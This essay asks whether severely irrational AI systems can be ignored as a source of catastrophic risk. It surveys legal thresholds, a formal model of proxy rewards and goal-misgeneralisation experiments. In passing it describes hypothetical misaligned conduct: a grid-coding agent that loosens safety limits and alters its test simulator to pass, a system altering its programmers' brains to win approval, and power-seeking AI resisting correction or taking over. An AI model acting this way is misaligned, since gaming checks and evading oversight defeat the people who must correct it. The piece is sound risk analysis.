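# Can very irrational AI systems be ignored as a source of catastrophic risk?

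## The claim and its terms

Researchers who work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) study how AI systems could cause harm on a very large scale, and which kinds of system deserve the most attention. Much of their work concerns systems that are highly capable and misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their designers or users intended. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the standard argument that such systems pose an existential risk ("x-risk"). The argument begins with the claim that any superhuman system, meaning one somewhat more capable than the most capable human, is likely to be goal-directed. A system that contradicts itself, misreads its surroundings or does something different each time it runs fits that description badly. Some writers on AI risk conclude that a severely irrational system is too incompetent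 to cause a catastrophe, and that people who work on catastrophic risk can ignore it.

Other writers doubt that rationality is the right thing to look at. Krueger's *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* discusses the thesis that AI systems become more rational as they become more capable. A commenter on the post claimed that a system need not be very rational to pose a significant existential risk, since it could simply be a very powerful replicator or optimiser.

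Most of these systems are built on language models. A language model is a neural network that a developer has trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and has then usually trained further to follow instructions. It normally picks each next piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same request can produce different answers. An AI agent uses a language model to take actions as well as produce answers. Software gives the model a task and some tools, such as a web browser or an e-mail account. The software then carries out each action the model picks and feeds the result back to it, until the task ends or someone stops it. The agent's authority is the power to act that people have given it through such accounts, or through machines or weapons.

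Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system tries actions, a scoring rule gives the results a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. A scoring rule that doesn't match what the designers intended is one source of misaligned systems. Some odd behaviour during training is deliberate. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) give the example of random actions, which look irrational one at a time but let the system explore and so earn more reward in the end.

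### The argument

Written out in steps, the claim runs as follows.

1. Causing a catastrophe takes a long series of well-chosen actions, often against resistance.
2. A very irrational system cannot produce such a series.
3. People will notice and stop the lesser harm that it does.
4. So people concerned with catastrophe can ignore very irrational systems.

The first two premises rule out a planned catastrophe. They have some initial appeal, because every step of a long plan is a chance for error and an opponent can exploit each mistake. The argument needs the third premise to cover unplanned catastrophes, since small harms could otherwise add up to a large one. This premise assumes that damage comes in stages, each small enough to survive and visible enough to prompt a response. It would not cover a catastrophe caused by one or two actions, so only the first premise could rule that out.

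The next section states premise 1 in its strongest form, including a formal version by Marklund and colleagues. Possible counterexamples are in "Accidents that need no plan" and "Irrational parties in bargaining and military crises". Three sections cover premise 2: "Absurd goals and inconsistent preferences", "Whether more capable systems are less erratic" and "How much error a dangerous plan can survive". The evidence on premise 3 is mainly in "Capable agents with poor judgement: the incidents of 2026", and the last section, "What the evidence supports", returns to the conclusion.

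### Four kinds of irrationality

Premise 2 depends on what "very irrational" means, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in their survey that AI has no unified definition of a rational agent. Researchers have borrowed from economics, philosophy and psychology. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi do separate rational reasoning from rational behaviour. An agent behaves rationally if it acts to achieve the best expected outcome, and it may do this without reasoning correctly. They link this to an older distinction in the study of humans between epistemic rationality, which concerns beliefs, and practical rationality, which concerns action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, includes both in his definition. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a blog post, quotes him as defining rationality as what systematically promotes either an accurate picture of the world or the achievement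 of goals. The post argues that nothing in a language model's initial training on text directly promotes either, and that the model imitates rational behaviour from its training text and may at some point switch to imitating something else.

The standard also has to be a modest one. Perfect rationality, in the survey's terms, means maximising expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability) with every single action, and in most environments no agent can do that. The economist Herbert Simon proposed bounded rationality instead: people short of time, knowledge or computing power take the first option that is good enough. If "irrational" meant anything below perfection, every human being would qualify, and premise 2 would be false at once, because human beings have planned and fought world wars. A very irrational system must therefore fall far short of an ordinary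 standard, and it can do so in at least four ways. It may have inconsistent preferences, hold badly founded beliefs, fail to take the means to its own ends, or behave erratically. ("Belief" and "preference" describe patterns in what a system does. Nothing here turns on whether it has an inner life.)

A hypothetical example helps to distinguish these. Suppose a university laboratory runs an agent as its night assistant. The agent can order supplies, send samples by courier, operate a pipetting robot and change the freezer settings. Its task is to keep a set of experiments going until the staff return in the morning. When it is working properly, it does all of this well.

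Suppose the agent now has inconsistent preferences. It ranks protocol A above B because A is quicker, B above C because B is cheaper, and C above A because C wastes less material. Whichever protocol it has chosen, it prefers another, so it cancels the order, pays the fee and starts again, and it can repeat this cycle until the budget runs out. This is preference incoherence, which means that no single goal describes the agent's behaviour. The agent still handles the robot and the courier as skilfully as before, and can still do anything that takes only a short series of competent actions. The cycle also wouldn't disrupt a project for which all three protocols worked equally well. Incoherent preferences prevent the agent from sticking to a project only if the conflict between them affects that project.

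With badly founded beliefs, the same agent reads a smudged label, concludes that a tube of a dangerous strain holds a harmless one, and keeps believing this after two tests have indicated otherwise. It then packs the tube correctly for a harmless sample, fills in the right form for one, and books a courier to a school. The tube gets delivered because the agent carries out every step after the first competently. How much a false belief weakens an agent depends on what the belief is about. A commenter under *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* imagined an agent that is perfectly rational except for an unshakeable belief that 51 is a prime number (it is 3 times 17). That agent would get some arithmetic wrong and very little else. A false belief about how freezers work would keep spoiling any plan that involved freezers.

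An agent can also have settled aims and sound beliefs but fail to act on them. Suppose an AI laboratory assistant aims to keep cell cultures alive. It records in its log that the cooling tank will run dry at three in the morning and that opening a valve would refill it, but it leaves the valve shut. Such an agent is unlikely to carry out a long scheme of its own. It can still ruin whatever depends on its acting, so the harm it can do grows roughly with the responsibility the staff have given it. Its failure to act may ruin a freezer of samples in a laboratory, and would do much more harm in the control room of a chemical plant.

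The erratic version does the work well on nineteen nights. On the twentieth, with the same instructions and the same samples, it throws out the contents of a freezer. Its capability, which is what it can achieve when it performs well, is as high as ever, while its reliability, which is how often it achieves that, has dropped. A scheme that needed a good performance every night for a month would probably fail. A harm that needed one good performance, or one bad one, would be quite likely to happen within the month, and likelier still if the university ran fifty copies of the agent. (Hägele and colleagues have measured this fault in real models as error-incoherence, which "Whether more capable systems are less erratic" defines.)

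An agent can be incapable without being irrational. Suppose that the assistant cannot work the robot. It estimates this limit accurately and has one consistent aim, and each night it leaves a note asking for help. It is not irrational, and it is probably the least dangerous of the assistants unless the staff put it in charge of something that needs the missing skill. Much of Premise 2's appeal comes from treating "irrational" as another word for "incapable". Of the four faults, only the failure to act on one's own ends comes close to disabling an agent in general, and an agent with that fault can still do harm by omission.

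A strange goal does not make a system irrational. Suppose the assistant keeps all its skill but has a single aim, to fill the building with as many blue-capped tubes as possible. It meets the standards above, even if visitors would call it mad, because its aim is consistent, its beliefs are accurate, and it acts on them every night. It is misaligned and keeps all of its power. The commenter who gave the prime-number example described a similar system, which values paper clips but attaches a large penalty to any future in which one meaningless string of characters appears on paper. The commenter said this preference is not strictly irrational, but also argued that a sufficiently powerful agent would tend to remove all such oddities when it designed its successor, since an opponent could, for instance, use the string to threaten it. But the commenter conceded that these systems were almost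 rational, with one small defect added, and that messier ones, including humans, might not remove their oddities in this way.

It can be hard to tell these cases apart from outside. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models often appear irrational because people evaluate them by measures other than their training goals, not because they achieve those goals badly. A system that looks confused may be pursuing the wrong goal quite well.

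### What counts as a catastrophe

The lowest of the three bars in use here is legal. California's Senate Bill 53, in the copy of the statute that the policy archive AGORA keeps (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

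- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human being committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This list may exclude disasters that irrational systems cause by mistake. Suppose an agent cuts the power to a hospital because it has mistaken the building for an empty warehouse, and sixty patients die. The death toll meets the threshold, but it is doubtful that the incident meets the rest of the definition. Murder normally requires a state of mind that is absent in a mistake, and the agent has not evaded anyone. The legislature did consider such cases, since its findings mention malfunctions as well as malicious use, but the definition fits conduct that looks deliberate much better than it fits error.

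New York's RAISE Act shows that a legislature can define catastrophic harm differently. Its original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. It required more victims than California's law but covered more kinds of mistakes, because it included unsupervised AI conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the old definition with California's almost word for word, including the thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1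 billion and the same three kinds of conduct. The new definition omits recklessness and gross negligence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The threshold for a global catastrophe is far higher. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, hold that an event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify. An event with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of loss does, even if some region escapes unharmed. They deliberately leave the range between these vague. Their historical examples include the Black Death, the 1918 influenza pandemic and both world wars. The 10 million figure is 200,000 times California's 50 people, so an incident can meet the legal definition of a catastrophe and still be far too small to count as a global one. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI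 Risks*, uses a similar threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

An existential catastrophe is permanent as well as large. Bostrom and Cirkovic count a risk as existential if it threatens the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic reduction in its quality of life. In the debate about AI, the two outcomes that matter most are human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, and "existential catastrophe" means either of these below. Humanity could not recover from such an event, so, as Bostrom and Cirkovic point out, it could not learn from the first one. This is a problem for premise 3, which relies on people noticing a harm and then responding to it. Premise 1, however, becomes more plausible as the harm becomes more severe, because a single bad action can kill fifty people, but it is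 much harder to think of one that would permanently end human control.

### Two readings of "ignored"

The argument's conclusion can mean that irrational systems are not a source of takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. It can also mean that they are not a source of any catastrophe, whatever threshold defines one. The first reading is narrower and easier to defend, because a takeover almost by definition involves overcoming people who resist, but support for it is not support for the second. Chin separates hazards of competence, where a model succeeds at something people do not want, from hazards of incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. A takeover is a hazard of competence, while the hospital blackout is a hazard of incompetence, so showing that irrational systems cannot seize power does not rule out the blackout. Only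 two of the six catastrophic risks that Chin examines are losses of control, one sudden and one gradual; the others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict.

On either reading, "ignored" is a stronger word than "ranked lower". Bostrom and Cirkovic accept that attention is scarce and that people have to compare risks to divide it. They also count a danger as a risk until someone can rule it out, so an empty cave is unsafe for someone who does not know whether there is a lion inside. People disagree about how sure one must be before ignoring a risk. In the discussion of Krueger's thesis, one participant held that setting a concern aside should take much stronger evidence than raising it. Another replied that high confidence is the wrong target and that people should try to reduce existential risk as fast as they can. Under the first standard,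 the case for ignoring irrational systems has to come close to proof, while under the second it only has to show that the same hours of work would improve safety more elsewhere.

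## The argument that catastrophe requires competence

The simplest argument for premise 1 comes from arithmetic. Suppose that some harm requires 20 correct choices in a row, each from ten options of which only one is correct. A system that picks at random would succeed, on average, once in 10^20 attempts, which would take about three million years at a million complete attempts a second. A skilled system that picks the correct option 99 per cent of the time would succeed in about 82 per cent of attempts.

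These figures change a great deal if the task is more forgiving or the system more accurate. If five of the ten options would do at each step, a random system succeeds about once in a million attempts. Real tasks often have more than one workable route, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an agent does not need the best plan, because several plans will be good enough. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time completes all 20 steps on about 12 attempts in 100. So the arithmetic rules out systems whose choices are close to random, but none of the irrational night assistants in the first section was close to random. It also leaves out repeated attempts and the correction of errors, covered in "How much error a dangerous plan can survive", and any harm that needs only one wrong action, covered in "Accidents that need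 no plan".

### Harm without a struggle for power

The arithmetic also leaves out opposition, and opposition strengthens the case for premise 1. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares a power-seeking AI system with a nuclear plant that melts down. Contamination from the plant is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to escape the clean-up. A capable system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith accepts that systems which do not seek power may cause a lot of harm, but he thinks that the power they already have limits this harm, and that they will not try to keep that power when people intervene. If so, it is hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became existential. This is also the best argument for premise 3.

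People set the limit, and it is high for a system that already runs a chemical plant. Carlsmith's argument also covers only existential catastrophe, not less severe catastrophes. He adds in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison than contamination because they replicate themselves, although they too lack the agency and intelligence he has in mind.

The systems that worry Carlsmith have skills that bring real power, such as hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power would do for them. This excludes, for example, a robot that twitches at random. But Carlsmith does not require a planner to maximise expected utility, to plan in all circumstances, or to keep the same objectives from one situation to the next. A system with rather inconsistent preferences could still be one he considers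 dangerous.

### A formal version

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize the intuition mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their conclusion comes close to premises 1 and 2 combined: "Catastrophic risk arises due to extraordinary competence rather than incompetence."

The paper's model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The agent follows a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy, where an outcome is the whole history that follows. A function called the true reward represents the designer's preferences by giving every outcome a number between -1 and 1. "Consequentialist" in the title means that only the outcome counts, however the agent brings it about. The designer's preferences are too complicated to write down in full, so the agent works from an approximation,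 the proxy reward. The agent is extremely capable, in that it knows how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two baselines, each based on a different kind of ignorance. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. The typical example is an untrained neural network with random settings. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward that any such policy can achieve, and they think of it as the designer's position before anyone has deployed an AI. An agent with an uninformed reward function knows the environment perfectly but pursues an objective unrelated to the environment or the designer's wishes. The primordial value is the best expected true reward that such an agent can achieve.

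A humanoid robot shows how far apart these values can be. If an untrained network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there, and it would need training to do anything more, good or bad. A superintelligent robot that maximises the score a random network gives to its camera images would do everything in its power to produce the highest-scoring images, and the resulting world may look nothing like the present one. Marklund and colleagues take this to be the general pattern. In the cases they have in mind, the contemporary value is well above zero, while the primordial value is close to zero because the vast majority of outcomes are worth almost nothing to the designer.

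The safety threshold can be no higher than the contemporary value and no lower than the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. The half standard deviation allows for some spread in the results of the agent with the random objective. Any performance below the threshold counts as catastrophic. In an invented example, the contemporary value might be 0.6, the lower limit 0.01 and the threshold 0.5.

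The main theorem states how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain if the capable agent is to stay at or above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1 / a) × D(s, p)

Here s is the safety threshold and p is its lower limit. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It compares a coin that lands heads with probability s to one that lands heads with probability p, and it grows as p shrinks. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent aiming at exactly that outcome would reach it, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and a is the highest attainability of any outcome. If every particular outcome is usually out of reach, a is tiny and the requirement is enormous, because the designer would have to mark out a huge number of acceptable outcomes to make sure that at least one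 was available.

The theorem needs several conditions. The designer must settle the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. What the designer wants must be independent of what the environment makes possible. The true rewards of different outcomes must also be independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is good gives the agent no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this last condition is a limitation. It is a serious one, because a company that dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday. They prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with equal rewards within each group and independent rewards across groups. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation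 to later work.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent may take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. Their formula can also give a much smaller requirement. With the invented numbers above and an attainability of one in a billion, it gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is far less than the text on which developers train a language model. In the formula, the requirement depends on the rarity of acceptable outcomes rather than the length of their descriptions. For D alone to reach a terabyte, p would have to be a decimal with nearly five trillion zeros after the point. It may be that small, because almost every possible sequence of log entries is gibberish, but Marklund and colleagues do not estimate p.

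The most practical example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that develops and maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company's staff keep running the grid as they do now. If it acts at random, they expect only minor problems, because even writing a change that the company would accept takes considerable skill. But suppose the agent is superintelligent and its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The proxy reward rises while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designer can usually close a loophole after finding it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that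 there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an AI's capability by the right amount averts catastrophe, as their model defines it, and still yields something of value. In this theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, the agent starts from the uninformed policies that tie for best. The proxy reward pulls it away from them, and a penalty holds it back. However little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some strength of pull with which the agent does better than the contemporary value. This works because some of the tied policies suit the real environment better than others, and even a very noisy proxy favours the better ones on average. A weak pull towards the proxy therefore helps, but a strong one leads back to the capable agent of the main theorem. The theorem requires only that the numbers of policies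 and outcomes are finite and that the tied policies have some chance of differing in how well they turn out. It does not give the size of the benefit or a way to find the right strength.

### What the model shows about incompetence

The model largely assumes that ignorance is harmless. Its threshold for catastrophe cannot be higher than the contemporary value, which is the performance of the best uninformed policy, so that policy can never count as catastrophic. If uninformed agents ran a reactor and even the best of them regularly caused meltdowns, the contemporary value would include those meltdowns, and the model would not class that agent's policy as catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that a policy without information about its environment cannot produce extreme results. This is convincing for the robot, because nearly every random pattern of joint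 movements makes it fall. It is less convincing where every available action is powerful. An agent that picks at random from valid commands, such as those that open and close a grid's circuit breakers, needs no skill to have an effect.

The definition also refers to the best uninformed policy, and a typical one might be much worse. Marklund and colleagues notice this, but reply that all uninformed policies will often do equally well in the settings they have in mind. But if one option is obviously safer than the rest, such as leaving a machine switched off, the best uninformed policy is to choose it every time. An agent that acted at random could then fall far below the threshold without contradicting the theorems.

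In the grid example, random behaviour is safe mainly because someone checks the code. Marklund and colleagues rely on this check but don't consider what would happen if the company let the agent change the live system directly, although they describe coding agents in general as operating software as well as writing it. Some bad changes are also harder for reviewers to catch than others. Suppose an agent writes clean code but believes that a sensor reports in Fahrenheit when it reports in Celsius. It sets the shutdown limit at 212 for a machine that must not go above 100 degrees Celsius. A tired reviewer could easily approve the change, and the protective shutdown would come far too late. The agent has loosened the limits, as in the original example, but here the proxy reward played no part.

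Because the contemporary value is an average, it can hide rare disasters. Suppose a policy earns 0.6 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and -1, the worst possible score, in the remaining case. Its average is about 0.598, which is above a threshold of 0.5, but anyone who works on catastrophic risk would care mostly about the one bad case. The same problem can arise in the simplified model that Marklund and colleagues use to explain their theorem, where every policy is either safe or unsafe and the contemporary value is the probability that a policy is safe. If that probability is 99 per cent, a policy chosen at random leads to an unsafe outcome one time in a hundred and still sets the standard for acceptable performance. Marklund and colleagues answer this only in part. They describe the variation in the rewards of uninformed policies as very small in their main illustration, but the theorems do not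 require it to be small.

The most important limitation is that an uninformed policy has no information, while the systems that people call irrational have a great deal. The night assistant that misread a label could still book a courier, and none of the four kinds of irrationality in the first section is a lack of information. Goldilocks' Law covers part of the range between no competence and full competence, but only for an agent that stays close to a harmless starting point. Marklund and colleagues liken this to the common practice of keeping a language model close to its state before reinforcement learning. The comparison is loose, because a language model in that state has already learned from an enormous amount of text, while the policies in the theorem have learned nothing. An agent that was expert in chemistry but hopeless at weighing evidence would be far from any uninformed policy,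 so these results do not show that it would be safe.

Marklund and colleagues also note that developers often freeze a system's settings before people use it, so that it no longer explicitly optimises an objective. They leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work. But the standard case of a catastrophe in their model is a superintelligent robot with a random objective, an agent many people would call irrational. The next section discusses such goals.

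### Losing the skill or losing the goal

Experiments with trained agents also separate competent failures from incompetent ones. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play simple video games and then changed the games. In one of them, CoinRun, a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When it was moved, the agent generally ignored it and made its way competently to the right-hand end. The agent had kept its skill but had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Another agent, trained to find a yellow line in a maze, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

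Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Under their formal test, it occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting and its movements are better described as those of something pursuing a goal than as those of an unoptimised mechanism. In a capability failure, by contrast, the CoinRun character dies or gets stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. He reserves the word "misaligned" for behaviour like the thief's, which is competent but unintended.

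Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralisation "might be more dangerous" than capability failure, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. The only risks they see in capability failures are "accidents due to incompetence", but they put no upper limit on how bad such accidents can be. Their experiments could not have shown a limit either, because a character that falls into a pit and one that runs past its coin both merely miss some points. The passage supports ranking goal failures above capability failures, but it does not support ignoring capability failures, least of all on the broader reading of the claim.

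Incompetence may also protect people only for a while. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a model of how the world works and a separate estimate of how good each result would be. A better model of the world makes the system less likely to blunder in unfamiliar situations, but if its estimate of what is good is biased, it can also plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A system that has a bad goal but understands the world too poorly to pursue it could therefore become dangerous when its developers improve that understanding. This gives them a reason to examine its goals before they do so.

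### Three conditions for losing control

Bengio and colleagues break competence down further, describing agency as resting on three properties that each come in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and acting on the preference, as a chess program does when it plays to win. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would deal with most categories of loss-of-control risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly treats agency as harmless in itself but dangerous in combination with other capabilities, such as deception.

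This makes premise 2 more precise. An irrational system poses no risk of loss of control if its irrationality removes one of the three properties. Some faults might do that. According to Bengio and colleagues, goal-directedness requires a lasting internal state that tracks what the system is pursuing. An agent whose aims changed at random every few minutes would lack such a state and could hardly work towards control of anything. Most faults are milder. Bengio and colleagues count a system as an agent even if it maximises utility only approximately, so ordinary lapses of rationality do not rule it out. A fault in its reasoning also does not change its affordances, which depend on its authority.

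Bengio and colleagues suggest that an agent deliberately limited to knowledge of one narrow field, such as driving, might be safe to operate if its limits made the risk of losing control small enough. They do not think that the risk disappears, and they warn that several narrow systems could collude. If deliberate limits cannot remove the risk completely, an accidental flaw in a system's reasoning is unlikely to do so more reliably. The general trend still favours the competence argument, because they expect a loss of control to become more likely and more severe as capability increases.

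Their claim about the three properties applies to loss of control, and they do not treat confused systems as harmless in other respects. They propose to build what they call a Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own. It would consider every plausible explanation of the evidence and give each its proper weight. One of their reasons is that a confident but wrong prediction could be catastrophic when an AI makes high-stakes decisions. A badly founded belief could then cause a catastrophe even if the system had no desire for power and no 20-step plan.

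## Absurd goals and inconsistent preferences

The superintelligent robot in Marklund and colleagues' model skilfully pursues a score that means nothing to anyone. Several writers have argued that no such machine could exist, because anything with such an absurd goal would be too stupid to be dangerous. If they are right, premise 2 holds at least for machines with absurd goals. Machines with contradictory preferences need separate treatment, because the debate about them is over whether inconsistency deprives an agent of power and whether a powerful agent could stay inconsistent.

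### A machine that misreads its purpose

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacks stories in which a superintelligent machine responds to a kindly instruction by doing something monstrous. In one, developers tell a machine to maximise human happiness, and it decides that rewiring people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars would be easier than building and running a world that suits them as they are. In the variant that gives the paper its title, the machine keeps everyone on an intravenous supply of dopamine. Loosemore finds a contradiction in the jar story, because the machine has to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it and also has to believe that benevolence might mean forcing people into jars. Most people would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this plan, and Loosemore thinks it odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

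Bill Hibbard made an earlier version of the objection in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined developers who train a neural network to recognise smiling faces and then use its output as a powerful AI's measure of success. The AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because the network might count them as smiles. Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. Loosemore has applied premise 2 to absurd goals in general, concluding that a machine so confused about a simple instruction would be confused about most other things as well, and so would never have become powerful.

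In his 2014 paper, he also argues that the stories assume a machine that reasons with explicit logical statements, calculates how desirable each state of the world would be, and treats its own conclusions as beyond question. He calls this last feature the doctrine of logical infallibility. But a very intelligent machine would know that many of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut some calculations short. Its programmers could point out that the plan with the drips is exactly the kind of result such errors produce, and the story only works if the machine answers that it doesn't care.

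Loosemore thinks that no coherent system could know it was fallible and go on acting as if it weren't. In his view, it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself so that many weak constraints settled each decision together and no single goal statement could ruin everything. He believes that human minds work this way, which would give his design about seven billion working examples, while the logical machine has none. Another version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, claims only that the redesigned machine would probably be safer.

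### Understanding a goal and having it

The usual reply is that the machine in these stories understands what its designers meant but has no motive to act on it. A planning system has to predict what each plan would lead to and score the results. In the smiley-face story, the predictions may be excellent, and may even include the programmers' horror. But the scores come from the network that recognises smiles, and the programmers' horror doesn't lower them. So the AI can tell a smiley face from a human face, contrary to Hibbard's second assumption, and still fill the galaxy with smiley faces.

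In a passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky blames the opposite intuition on a picture of AI as a ghost in the machine, which receives its code as instructions and can read them generously where the programmer has made a mistake. In reality, there is no second agent behind the code to interpret it. Loosemore answers that no ghost is necessary, because developers could add code that compares the machine's goals with what the programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but he warned that developers could get the checking code wrong too. For example, a machine that aims to make its programmers satisfied with its code might do best by altering their brains. Loosemore finds this puzzling, because a machine that has to ask before it acts would have to ask before altering anyone's brain.

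He is right about a machine that must ask first whatever its plan, but not about one that maximises approval, because that machine will take the quickest route to a "yes". Neither machine is stupid, and which one developers end up with depends on their own skill.

The argument from fallibility has a similar gap. Knowing that one makes mistakes is a good reason to check one's reasoning, but a mistake is always a mistake by some standard. If the night assistant that wants to fill the building with blue-capped tubes learns that the university wanted experiments instead, it has not found an error in its calculations about tubes. It would have a reason to change course only if it already wanted to do what the university intended, so the self-repair that Loosemore predicts would occur only in machines that already had roughly the right aim.

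If developers have to write the goal before the machine is intelligent enough to understand it, the machine's later understanding won't help unless the original goal directs the machine to use it. This is a serious worry about a machine with a hand-written goal, but it applies less neatly to language models, which learn a great deal about what people mean before developers train them to behave in any particular way. Language models are also closer to Loosemore's preferred design than to his logical machine, since no single line of code holds their goals. In a note added to his old essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky denies that he ever expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values. He thinks the difficulty is getting it to pursue the right goals.

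Language models have nevertheless made the cruder stories less plausible. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours, it refused, explaining that the purpose of a cure was to reduce suffering.

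This is good evidence that such a model doesn't misread the instruction, but much weaker evidence about what it would do, because a system with very different aims could understand the question and give the same answer. Thorstad himself remarks that a system bent on disempowering people would gain little by announcing it. The behaviour of agents with real tools is better evidence, and "Capable agents with poor judgement: the incidents of 2026" describes several cases.

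Loosemore's intuition is right about agents that are generally confused. An agent that misunderstood ordinary words in every context could not carry out simple tasks, let alone a conspiracy. But the CoinRun agent in the previous section shows that a bizarre goal is poor evidence of general confusion.

### Pinker's two arguments

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the case against absurd goals to a much wider audience. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he describes a system that pursues one goal, such as making paper clips, and is oblivious to every other, such as not turning people into paper clips. He calls it "artificially stupid" and says no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and give it power.

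The charge of stupidity is hard to reconcile with Pinker's own definition of intelligence. As quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), Pinker defines it as the ability to find new means to a goal, and calls the goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". By this definition, a machine that keeps inventing better ways to make paper clips is intelligent, even if it cares about nothing else. Pinker separates intelligence from goals to argue that a very clever robot need not want to take over the world. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly suggests that stories in which AI develops a will to survive and commandeers resources reveal more about people than about language models. But separating intelligence from goals also means that a clever robot's goals need not be sensible.

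This objection does not refute Pinker's claim about society. In a letter that appears in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he grants that a machine designed only to make paper clips might wreak havoc, and argues that this is why nobody would build one. He thus gives up the idea that the machine is too stupid to be dangerous, and relies instead on its designers' good sense. That is reasonable when designers choose a goal deliberately, but it helps less with goals that training produces by accident, such as the CoinRun agent's preference for running to the right.

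Low intelligence can also be a reason for concern. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2016) argues that any threat AI poses comes from machines that are too dumb. He considers these machines a real and present danger to individual people but not to humanity, so he rules out an existential catastrophe.

### Whether intelligence and goals can vary independently

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general principle behind these replies the orthogonality thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes it roughly as the claim that a system's intelligence has no built-in relationship to its final goals, which are the things it values for their own sake. Training a system to be very good at choosing means to ends therefore doesn't guarantee that its ends will include human welfare or a dislike of power.

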